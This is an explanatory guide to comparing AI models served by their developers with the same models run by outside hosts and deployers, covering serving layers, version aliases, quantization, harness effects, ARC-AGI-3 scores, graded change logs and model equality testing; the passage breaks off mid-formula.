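# Comparing AI systems run by their developer with the same models run by outside deployers when baseline data are missing

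## What is being compared and what a baseline is

Large AI models usually reach the public both directly from the organisation that trained them and through other companies, which sell access to the same models or build them into their own products. Each company's system has its own instructions, filters, hardware and update dates. Comparing these systems means finding out how much their safety and performance differ, and why. This is fairly simple if somebody measured both systems under the same conditions beforehand, and much harder otherwise.

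A customer might read Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.7 and then select that model in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of what AI companies disclose about changes after release, reports that Anthropic states in the card that it ran the evaluations on the final released version. GitHub says that Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Anthropic host its Claude models, and it runs prompts and answers through its own filters for harmful or offensive content. This raises the question of whether the system card applies to the model in Copilot.

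Anthropic's measurements of a model apply in part to the same model run by an outside deployer. Results about the model's knowledge and abilities probably carry over, because the underlying trained model should be the same. Rates of refusal or harmful answers may not, since they also depend on the system around the model. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic reports certain dangerous-capability results as the highest value across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards, so those figures do not describe the released version alone.

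In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) express a system's behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding around them (prompt, memory, tools, interface) and C is the context of use. They describe two hypothetical clinical assistants built on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first answer, while the other makes the model ask about medical history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Tests of the model alone cannot distinguish the two assistants. The example shows only that systems built on the same model can behave differently, and the size of the difference between any real pair has to be measured.

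OpenAI made a similar distinction when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone may download. It called its safety report a model card rather than a system card because the models would be used in many different systems, and it warned that some companies would need extra safeguards to match the protections on OpenAI's own products. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) assigns the task of writing the missing documentation to the companies that build models into systems, on the grounds that they are well placed to do it.

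### Developers, deployers and hosts

The developer is the organisation that trained the model. A deployer is an outside organisation that runs the model or builds it into its own product. A host is a deployer that mainly sells access to models made by others. An endpoint is an address where one organisation answers requests to a model. The developer's endpoint is called the official endpoint.

One company can hold several of these roles. Microsoft's Azure hosts OpenAI models for Copilot, and Microsoft fine-tuned an OpenAI model to make Raptor mini and developed MAI-Code-1-Flash itself. Google develops Gemini and hosts Claude. An evaluator therefore has to assign the roles separately for each model. Sometimes the developer has no part in running the system. Moonshot AI developed Kimi K2.7 Code, but GitHub and Microsoft run it on Azure and send Moonshot no prompts. GitHub warns that this model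 may be less aligned than the others in Copilot and advises customers to evaluate it themselves before enabling it. Even within one product, the host can depend on the customer's plan. Copilot's inline suggestions run on Azure for business customers and on Fireworks AI, a specialist host, for free and student users.

### The layers of a served system

A served system consists of a model's weights and its configuration, which is everything else that shapes an answer. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a hosted model by eight properties: model variant, provider, protocol, usable context length, price, speed, reliability and time of measurement. The time of measurement matters because an endpoint can change between tests.

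The weights are the numbers that training produced. The developer controls them while they are private, but once it publishes them, any host can alter its own copy. How much an evaluator may claim about the weights depends on how precisely the evidence identifies them. Li and colleagues distinguish claims about a checkpoint, which require evidence of the exact released weights, from claims about a named variant (such as an "instruct" or "thinking" edition) and claims about a whole family such as Qwen.

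Whoever runs the hardware chooses the numerical precision, which is the number of bits used for each of the model's weights. Lowering that number, called quantization, makes a model cheaper to run. Together AI, a host, states that it serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same weights at a precision it does not disclose. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) tested quantized builds of several open-weight models and reports that they still refused harmful requests and chose the unbiased option in multiple-choice tests, but produced unprompted stereotypes in about a quarter of open-ended answers. The essay gives no rate for the uncompressed models, so that figure does not show how much compression added. Ferrara treats the claim that more compression brings more bias as uncertain, because the result depends on which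 model does the scoring. His narrower conclusion still holds that an evaluation applies to the build tested and should state that build's precision.

Whoever runs the endpoint also controls the serving software, which loads the weights, groups requests into batches and spreads the computation over many chips. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* recorded that two GPT-5.2 models were running about 40% faster through the company's official endpoint, with their weights unchanged.

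Sampling settings govern how the software picks each token (a word or part of a word) from the probabilities the model produces. Temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most probable token. Top-p sampling restricts the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.99. Deployers can usually set these values in their requests, but the host's code applies them, and that code can fail while the settings stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes two such faults. In December 2024 the company found that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, because operations that should have agreed on that token ran at different numerical precisions. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code and removed the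 workaround, which exposed a second fault. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. Anthropic confirmed that this fault affected one model, Claude Haiku 3.5, and states that third-party platforms were not affected. For a few days, that model therefore ran less reliably on Anthropic's own service than on those platforms, so an evaluator should not assume that the developer's version is the correct one.

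Instructions, often called a system prompt, are the text that a company places before the user's words. Product builders and developers each write them for their own apps. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company's web and mobile apps start every conversation with such a prompt, and that updates to it do not apply to the Claude API, which programmers use. Anthropic publishes one version for current models, used in some chats with web search off; other chats use unpublished versions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a host may let product builders add their own message to every prompt, and that careless handling of this feature could let them bypass the model's guardrails.

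Filters are separate programs that inspect prompts or answers and block some of them. Any party in the chain can add one. Abraham and Bucknall found that Azure applies content filtering by default that OpenAI's official endpoint lacks. When Copilot uses Claude Fable 5, Anthropic runs safety classifiers, keeping prompts and outputs for that purpose, and GitHub applies its own filters. A refusal the user sees could come from the model or from either company's filter.

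Tools let a model search the web, run code or read files. The deployer usually decides which ones the model gets, though hosts supply some ready-made.

Routing determines which model or server receives a request. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 includes a router that OpenAI continuously trains on signals such as users switching models. API customers instead reach the thinking model directly. Hosts also route requests among servers that should be interchangeable. From 5 August 2025, Anthropic sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, and answers got worse. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Anthropic. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Deployers can add another layer of routing by spreading one model's traffic over several hosts.

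### Snapshots, aliases and update dates

A snapshot is a name for one fixed model version, and an alias is a name that its owner can point to a new version. Readers cannot tell the two apart by the form of the name. For example, Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model in use in ChatGPT, and the company's changelog has entries dated 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026 for new versions behind the alias.

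Deployers do not always follow on the same day. On Azure, Microsoft lets a customer move to a new version when it becomes the default, wait until the current version retires, or opt out of automatic upgrades, in which case the deployment stops working at retirement. Suppose that a developer points its alias at version B on 10 March and that a deployer switches two weeks later:

| | 1–9 March | 10–23 March | From 24 March |
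|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's endpoint | Version A | Version B | Version B |
| Deployer's product | Version A | Version A | Version B |

Someone who tests the developer's system and the deployer's on 15 March under the same product name is comparing version A with version B, and may blame the deployer's filters for a change the developer made. Tests on 5 March and 30 March would each compare matching versions, but the 5 March results could not serve as a baseline for the 30 March results because the version changed in between.

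A developer and an outside deployer can retire the same model months apart. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its official endpoint on 20 April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later by Abraham and Bucknall's count. Fixes can also reach platforms at different times. Anthropic finished rolling out its fix for the routing error on its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September 2025, and on Bedrock by 18 September.

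An update history is the dated list of such changes to one served system, and must cover the configuration as well as the weights. A silent update is a change in behaviour that nobody has publicly tied to a named version and date. Pinning a snapshot only partly protects against silent updates. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model ID but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. Public documents also do not normally let an outsider confirm that the system now in service is the one the developer evaluated.

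### Four ways to lack a baseline

A baseline is a measurement, taken under known conditions, that an evaluator compares another measurement with. It can be missing in four ways, and each leaves the evaluator with different information to use.

Often one of the two systems has no earlier measurement, as when a deployer launches a product on another company's model without testing the combination. Testing both systems now shows how they currently differ, but not whether the gap has widened or narrowed.

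In other cases, both sides have results, but from different settings. The French government's compar:IA platform, where people compare models' answers in French, at first ran open-weight models without a system prompt, while proprietary models typically come with default instructions. The operators later adopted more consistent rules, but *compar:IA* (2026) cautions that the older data may reflect the inconsistency, and that some hosts may have served quantized versions without disclosing it. Such results still describe how each whole system performed under its own settings, and they can show which differences are worth retesting under shared settings.

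The developer may also have withdrawn a version. OpenAI removed the image models DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from its API on 12 May 2026, and its *Deprecations* page lists 1 December 2026 as the shutdown date for three more image-model names, one of them an alias. Saved answers can show how a withdrawn version responded to recorded inputs. If a host still runs the version, it can be tested on new inputs, but under that host's configuration.

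The last gap is incident counts without exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. A system with 12 incidents in a million sessions has a better record than one with four incidents in 100,000 sessions, which is a rate of 40 per million. The rate also depends on the unit of use. During Anthropic's routing error, at most 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected in any hour, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Counts without exposure can show that a kind of failure occurs and how it unfolds, but not which of two systems fails more often.

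### What makes a comparison fair

A comparison is fair if it isolates the difference it claims to measure and if nobody chose either side's settings to favour that side. Either condition can fail without the other. An evaluator who leaves Azure's default filter on and reports that Azure "runs a less capable model" may not have favoured either side, but has attributed the combined effect of the model and filter to the model alone. Li and colleagues guard against this mistake. Customers in their sample chose their own providers and tasks, so they decline to claim that one provider causes lower latency than another unless the comparison covers the same model and similar requests. The second condition fails when, for example, a developer tests its own endpoint with instructions it has tuned for weeks and the deployer's endpoint with none.

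Identical settings do not guarantee a fair comparison either. Chocolatine, a model on the French platform, needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably with the rest. Running it without one, as the platform then ran other open-weight models, put it at a disadvantage. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three models under four sets of surrounding instructions, producing 180 transcripts. The instructions meant to help users check an answer raised one model to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another. Those models had different weights. Two exact copies of one model should respond to the same instructions much more alike, but this may not hold once a host has fine-tuned or compressed its copy.

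## Choosing the question and the settings to match

The question of whether a deployer's system is "as good as the original" can mean several things, and each needs a different test. One customer wants to know whether the deployer runs the model properly, another whether its product is safe, and a regulator may want to know who is responsible when it is not. An evaluator should settle the purpose first because it shapes every later decision, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which gives outside evaluators guidance from nine countries and the European Union. The draft practices announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, also begin with the objective and are meant for deployers and developers too.

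### Four questions that are easy to confuse

| Question | What to hold equal | What may vary | What a result allows an evaluator to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faithful serving:** does the deployer run the model as released? | Model version, prompts, sampling settings and length limits, with added instructions and filters off where possible | Hardware, serving software, numerical precision | The deployer's answers do, or do not, differ detectably from the developer's model on these prompts |
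| **Equal-settings performance:** does the deployer's endpoint do tasks as well? | Tasks, harness, instructions, sampling settings, scoring | Whatever the host controls behind the endpoint, including errors and cut-off answers | One endpoint completes more of these tasks than the other at these settings |
| **Product safety:** is the finished product as safe for its users? | Users' requests, the definition of harm, scoring | Model version, instructions, filters, tools and any other choice the companies made | Users who make these requests get harmful answers more often from one product |
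| **Cause:** did the deployer's choices produce the difference? | Everything except the part under test | One part at a time, then parts in combination | Replacing this part changes the failure rate by this much while the other parts stay as they are |

An endpoint can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A host might compress a model so lightly that its test scores don't change, so the endpoint performs as well as the released model without serving it exactly. An endpoint's scores can also change for reasons unrelated to its weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, tested gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. The setting for how much the model should reason did not reach Bedrock correctly, so the model performed the same at all three levels. That fault can lower or raise a score, but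 it is not evidence about which weights Bedrock runs.

Product safety differs even more from faithful serving. A deployer that runs the exact weights with no filter could expose its users to more harm than a competitor that runs a compressed copy behind a strict filter.

The question also determines how to count errors. In its experiment on hosts, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then scored any remaining error as a wrong answer. For the results it normally publishes, it repeats requests until almost no errors remain. Counting errors as wrong answers makes sense when comparing performance or finished products, since a user who gets an error message has no answer. It would mislead someone checking whether a host serves the model faithfully, because a busy server can refuse requests while running the right model.

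Evaluators should score both systems the same way, whatever question they are asking. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes this a fixed rule, but says that how strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on the goal. Its guidance covers automated tests of capability and not tests of safeguards. The rule matters at least as much for safeguards, because a grader that was more lenient towards one company's answers would make that company's product look safer. An evaluator who wants to show that two systems are equal must also decide beforehand how large a difference would be unimportant.

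### How much the set-up changes a score

Epoch AI's analysis suggests that some settings hardly matter and others can outweigh the difference between two models. Popular testing programs use different prompts for GPQA-Diamond, a science test of 198 multiple-choice questions, and their default temperatures vary from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on the test with different prompts and temperatures, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. Prompt wording probably has little effect on a modern reasoning model in a test this simple, though 198 questions are too few to rule out an effect of a few points.

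The harness matters much more when a model has to work through a task with tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software, Epoch AI reports that changing the harness (which it calls a scaffold) made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In its review of the benchmark, Epoch AI concludes that the harness determines scores as much as the model's own abilities do. Evaluators can also make their own older scores unusable as baselines by changing the harness. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and scores improved significantly. It re-evaluated key models and now leaves the older results out of its default chart. Anyone who compared a deployer's new score with a developer's score from before the upgrade would credit the deployer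 with the evaluator's improvements.

The interface a harness uses to send requests can change the result. Most hosts accept OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which makes it convenient for testing many models. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API. MiniMax reports a 23-percentage-point difference between its own interface and Chat Completions on tau-bench, which tests how a model deals with a simulated user. Both developers have an interest in the better score, but their figures show why a shared interface may affect some models' scores more than others'.

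To measure the effect of the host, Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, kept everything else constant and averaged four runs. Scores differed between hosts for every model. Hosting was noticeably worse for GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than for the more established Qwen3. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or truncated answers, and some capped answers at a shorter length than they advertised. Gpt-oss-120b needed room for more than 32,000 tokens on this test, but several hosts set lower limits.

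Epoch AI calls the host the biggest source of variation in results, especially for open models, but also says that the harness has the largest single effect on SWE-bench Verified. These claims rest on different tests, so they don't establish a general ranking. The host experiment compared performance under equal settings. Some endpoints did worse, often for reasons such as length limits, which an evaluator can detect and sometimes avoid. There is no evidence from the experiment that those hosts had altered the weights.

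### Matched settings and defaults

An evaluator can match settings by giving both systems the same instructions, sampling settings, limits and tools, or leave each system at its company's defaults.

Matching narrows down the cause of a difference. If two endpoints receive identical requests and one still does worse, the cause must be something the evaluator could not match, such as numerical precision or a hidden filter. Matching also prevents the evaluator from tuning one side more carefully than the other. Epoch AI says a standard harness is usually enough to compare models, and warns that customising it for each model risks tuning it to the test.

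Matching the settings may produce a system that nobody uses. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic supports only some of its features through the OpenAI-style interface. An evaluator who sends every request through that interface equalises the settings by switching off features that Anthropic's customers may rely on. The evaluator also has to choose whose settings to use, because two endpoints might perform equally when both use the developer's instructions but differently when both use the deployer's.

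Outsiders often cannot match the developer's instructions. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, compared five system prompts that Anthropic publishes with leaked versions for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. About a third of the published text was safety policy, while more than half of the leaked text was about tools and how to use them. Nobody outside Anthropic can verify the leaked versions, and part of the difference may exist because the published prompts are for chats with web search off. Still, an evaluator who copies a published prompt probably reproduces the general rules of conduct but misses most of the tool instructions.

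Default settings avoid these problems because they are what users get. The International Network recommends that test conditions resemble real use as far as is practical, which for a customer-facing application includes the form of the prompts and the style of interaction. For a safety comparison, this means testing the developer's finished chat product against the deployer's, since the developer's programming interface may lack the product's instructions and filters. But a difference at default settings could come from one or more layers of the served system, and it may disappear when either company next updates its product.

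Anyone deciding whether to adopt a product should start by testing it with its default settings. If those tests show a difference and someone intends to fix it or assign responsibility for it, they should then run matched tests. When a failure would be serious, both kinds of test are worth running even if the defaults show no difference, because a strict filter can hide a badly compressed model until the deployer relaxes the filter. A company that is choosing a host and will write its own instructions needs only a matched test, run with the settings it plans to use.

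Running both also helps the evaluator detect mistakes in the harness. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety reproduced OpenAI's reported GPT-5.4 scores with OpenAI's Codex agent before relying on its own set-up for a coding benchmark. After such a check, a low score with a common harness is less likely to result from a faulty installation.

### The ARC-AGI-3 scores of September 2026

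ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that ARC Prize, a nonprofit, uses to test AI agents. Players receive no instructions and have to discover the rules and goals by acting. The score reflects how efficiently they do so compared with people.

In July 2026, OpenAI objected to how ARC Prize ran the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with the reasoning retained and older material summarised instead of deleted (which it calls compaction), the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI says it trains its models with these settings and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, so its objection amounts to an argument for testing at the developer's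 defaults.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any API customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers could create "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if the settings and cost were clearly reported.

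The comparison in that headline is still weak. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for Opus 5, using the official harness, high instead of maximum reasoning effort, and games that ARC Prize does not publish. Sol's 38.3% came from a different harness, a different reasoning effort and different games. The two scores therefore don't compare the models under matched settings or with both at their developers' defaults.

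When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it both ways on the unpublished games. Its Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own context management, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the scores by reasoning effort, from which the differences follow:

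| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The 62.7% score fits the question about equal-settings performance, except that the comparison is between different developers' models, not two hosts of one model. The 99.9% score measures Astra's performance with features its developer designed for it. Of the four questions, this score is closest to the one about product safety, which also concerns a system with its developer's own choices in place, but it contains no information about harm.

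Neither score measures whether an outside host serves the model faithfully. OpenAI also offers Astra through Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but ARC Prize gives no separate scores for those hosts. A Bedrock customer could expect something like the higher score only if Bedrock supported the same context management and the customer's own software used it.

The difference between the two harnesses is evidence about cause if the reasoning effort is the same. The headline scores compare 62.7% at maximum effort with 99.9% at high effort. Context management added 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. Since ARC Prize changed retained reasoning and compaction together, these figures do not show how much either contributed. ARC Prize states in its testing policy that it uses a single run. The gap between harnesses is probably too large to be chance, but the gap between 98.6% at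 maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort may well be chance. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort, and one run at each setting is not enough to explain why.

Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison and says that the outlet's own launch coverage had also made it. With both models on the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

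The effect of reasoning effort also depended on the harness. Changing the effort moved Astra's score by as much as 45 points in the Standard harness but by about three in the Provider Adapter harness, perhaps partly because scores near 100% have little room to rise. An evaluator who changes only one of the two settings will miss this kind of interaction.

### Swapping one part at a time

To separate causes, an evaluator has to test the combinations that lie between the two companies' defaults. Suppose that a developer and a deployer offer chat products built on the same model version, with different instructions and different filters. The evaluator builds all four combinations, sends each the same 1,000 harmful requests and counts how often a harmful answer reaches the user. These failure rates are invented:

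| | Developer's filter | Deployer's filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer's instructions** | 2% | 4% |
| **Deployer's instructions** | 5% | 13% |

The developer's product fails 2% of the time and the deployer's 13%, a gap of 11 points. Switching the developer's product to the deployer's filter alone adds two points, and switching it to the deployer's instructions alone adds three. If the two effects simply added up, the deployer's product would fail 2 + 2 + 3 = 7% of the time. The six points above that are the interaction. Equivalently, the deployer's filter adds eight points under the deployer's instructions (13 − 5) but two under the developer's (4 − 2), a difference of six.

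Because the filter and the instructions interact, how much of the gap the filter caused depends on which instructions are in place. An evaluator who changed the filter first and the instructions second would attribute two points to the filter and nine to the instructions. Reversing the order would attribute three points to the instructions and eight to the filter. An evaluator who tested only three of the four combinations would find one of these splits and miss the other. The evaluator should report that the deployer's filter adds two points under the developer's instructions and eight under the deployer's own.

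We should expect some interaction because a filter acts on what the model produces. If a weak filter lets through a fixed share of harmful answers, more will get through when the model produces more of them. Under the developer's instructions, the deployer's filter lets through twice as many harmful answers as the developer's (4% against 2%). Doubling the 5% in the lower row gives 10%, which accounts for three of the six extra points. The other three suggest that the deployer's filter is worse at recognising harmful answers written under the deployer's instructions. Perhaps those instructions make the model speak as a fictional character, and the filter often mistakes its advice for fiction. Reading the answers that got through would help test this explanation.

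The table can also help the deployer choose a remedy. Adopting the developer's instructions would cut the deployer's failure rate to 4%, and adopting the developer's filter would cut it to 5%. Either change alone would remove most of the gap, so the deployer could start with the cheaper one.

This reasoning requires everything else to stay the same, including the model version, sampling settings and tools. If the deployer might also be running a compressed copy, the evaluator should either check first that the deployer is serving the original weights or treat the weights as a third part to swap, which raises the number of combinations from four to eight. Measured rates also have sampling error, and an interaction estimate is less certain than an estimate of a single swap's effect because it combines four rates instead of two.

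An outsider usually cannot move a company's filter to another endpoint. But instructions are only text, so an evaluator who has both sets of instructions can send each set to both endpoints and still fill in the table, as long as the endpoints add no instructions of their own. Each column then represents a whole endpoint, and the difference between columns reflects the combined effect of the filter, the serving software and anything else the host controls.

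## Finding out what each system runs and when it changed

Before comparing a developer's system with a deployer's, an evaluator needs to know which model version each side runs, with which settings, and since when. Otherwise an update to one system could look like a lasting difference between the two companies. The evaluator should begin with documents, which take little effort to check and help narrow the search, and then run behavioural tests to find changes that nobody documented.

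### Collecting the documents

The model's name is the easiest evidence to get. For each system, the evaluator should save the name in the request, the name and any other identifiers in the response, and the date and time. If the name is an alias, the evaluator also needs to know which snapshot it pointed to that day. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of the nine developers they studied publish a central list matching aliases to snapshots. The name in the response can help, but the company running the endpoint supplies it, and Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check it against the weights, instructions and filters in use.

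Changelogs and status pages provide dates. Eight of the nine developers keep a public changelog, but most entries are about new models and prices, and only two developers mark changes that matter for safety. A month without an entry is therefore weak evidence that the system did not change.

Retirement notices show when a version was due to be shut off, but hosts differ in how they handle requests for it after that date. For example, according to Groq's documentation for its Llama models, requests for older names automatically go to newer variants. A deployer that never changed its code could start getting answers from a different model on the retirement date, without an error message.

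For older dates, the evaluator can use archived web pages. Abraham and Bucknall used Internet Archive copies from twelve, six, three and one months before their scoring date. Archived copies usually narrow a change to an interval. If a host's page named version A on 1 June and version B on 1 September, the host edited the page between those dates, but the system itself may have changed earlier or later.

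The evaluator can then ask the companies any remaining questions. A deployer should know when it last edited its instructions, even if it never published the date.

### Building a graded change log

The evaluator should keep one log for each system and use the same columns in both, so that the dates line up. Each entry needs a date or interval, the layer of the served system that changed, the evidence, and a grade for how good that evidence is:

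| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Verified** | The evaluator checked the fact without relying on the company's word | The evaluator's saved answers show that a system began refusing a certain request between two test dates |
| **Stated by the provider** | The company that runs the system, or the model's developer, published or wrote it | Anthropic reports that it finished fixing a routing error on Amazon Bedrock on 18 September 2025 |
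| **Inferred** | Indirect evidence points to it | A host's archived pages name one version in June and another in September |
| **Unknown** | The evaluator looked and found nothing | The precision at which Groq serves gpt-oss-120b |

Unknowns are worth writing down, because only the evaluator knows whether an empty row means that nothing changed or that nobody looked.

Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 show what a log looks like with real dates. Anthropic published a technical report on 17 September that explained three overlapping faults. As InfoQ (2025) quotes it, each fault produced "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates", which left the company with a confusing mix of complaints. Besides the routing error and the faulty token selection described earlier, a misconfiguration corrupted some answers from the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API. It affected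 Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and Claude Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Entries from the logs for Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's platform and on Bedrock, merged by date, would look like this:

| Date in 2025 | System | Event | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | Anthropic | Answers get worse, according to users | Inferred at the time; Anthropic confirmed it in September |
| 5 August | Anthropic | Some requests start going to servers configured for longer inputs | Stated by the provider |
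| 12 August | Bedrock | The routing error starts here too, and later peaks at 0.18% of requests | Stated by the provider |
| 25 August to 2 September | Anthropic | Misconfigured servers corrupt some answers | Stated by the provider |
| 31 August | Anthropic | The routing error reaches 16% of requests in the worst hour | Stated by the provider |
| 16 September | Anthropic | The routing fix is complete | Stated by the provider |
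| 18 September | Bedrock | The routing fix is complete | Stated by the provider |
| August and September | Bedrock | Any changes Amazon made to its own filters or settings | Unknown until the evaluator checks Amazon's notices |

Someone who compared the two platforms on 31 August could have found Bedrock more reliable and attributed that to something Amazon did. The log is evidence for a different explanation and a reason to repeat the comparison after 18 September. But none of its entries count as verified, because the dates and rates all come from Anthropic.

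Companies also revise their accounts, so the evaluator should save dated copies of the pages. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident page on the company's status site, shows that on 12 September the company added Claude Opus 3 to the list of models affected by one of the faults, so a copy saved that morning would have omitted it.

A single event can need one grade for the change in a system's answers and another for the cause. If the evaluator's own tests show that the answers changed between Monday and Friday, the change is verified but its cause is at best inferred. A changelog entry documents a cause, but its effect on answers is often unmeasured.

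### What companies disclose

Abraham and Bucknall tried to find out how much an outsider can learn from documents alone. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety reports, plus four that apply only to hosts. They applied it to nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, and linked every score to a saved passage. When every company scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched for a counterexample before accepting the result.

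One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree. The scores also measure only what companies disclose, so a company with excellent internal records may still score badly.

The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. None gives outsiders a way to connect an answer from its endpoint to the safety evaluation of the system that produced it. Seven publish numerical safety results, but their reports usually name a model family instead of a snapshot. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without specifying which snapshot OpenAI tested, while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Only Anthropic names the snapshot, and outsiders still have to trust that the endpoint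 runs it.

The model versions behind the developers' chat products are even harder to identify. None of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot is running, and only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its changelog for programmers.

The model behind an alias can change often. DeepSeek has offered the name deepseek-chat continuously since May 2024, and its release notes record ten releases behind that name over nineteen months. DeepSeek published these changes, so an evaluator can at least add them to the log.

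Hosts add further differences, such as Azure's default content filter. Together AI is the only one of the seven hosts that discloses each model's numerical precision. Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the deployed files that changes if the files change. An evaluator can save the hash and request the same deployment later, but must trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies.

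The paper's text does not always match its counts. The text says that four of the nine developers document changes in the behaviour of particular versions, but the count beside it is three. The text also calls Cohere the highest-scoring company, but the ranking puts OpenAI first with 23 points to Cohere's 22. Cohere leads slightly only when scores are calculated as a percentage of the questions that applied to each company. The host scores have a more serious problem. If only Together AI discloses precision and only Replicate offers fixed identifiers, the other hosts can meet at most two of the four host criteria, yet four of them score three. The host totals are therefore unreliable. The central finding about developers is the same in the text and the tables.

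*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reaches a similar result. It reviews the documentation of seven developers and six hosts and finds that none publishes enough to trace a safety evaluation to the system in service. The paper also describes four small tests of running systems. One examined answers that steer the user towards something safer without refusing, and another compared endpoints serving DeepSeek V3. A third compared languages within one deployment, and the last repeated prompts for 30 days under settings meant to give repeatable answers. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the endpoint, the language and the date. The paper does not give a cause, because no public information ties those systems to a particular evaluated version. A change log would have the same gap, since it would record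 verified differences without showing what caused them.

### Testing whether two endpoints give the same answers

Behavioural tests can narrow this gap, but the obvious ones work badly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify themselves. The models could often name their family and developer, but they reliably answered fewer than 5% of direct questions about details such as size or precision, and they usually claimed another identity when instructed to. Comparing answers word for word also failed. The researchers set several hosts and their own copies of two models to always pick the most probable token, but the outputs never matched exactly across 100 prompts. Differences in hardware and software are enough to change the text.

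A useful test must therefore allow for variation between answers from the same model. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied it to language models. Let π(x) be the probability of choosing prompt x from the test set, P(y|x) the probability that the reference gives answer y to that prompt, and Q(y|x) the same probability for the endpoint under test. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that for every prompt and answer

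π(x)P(y|x) = π(x)Q(y|x).

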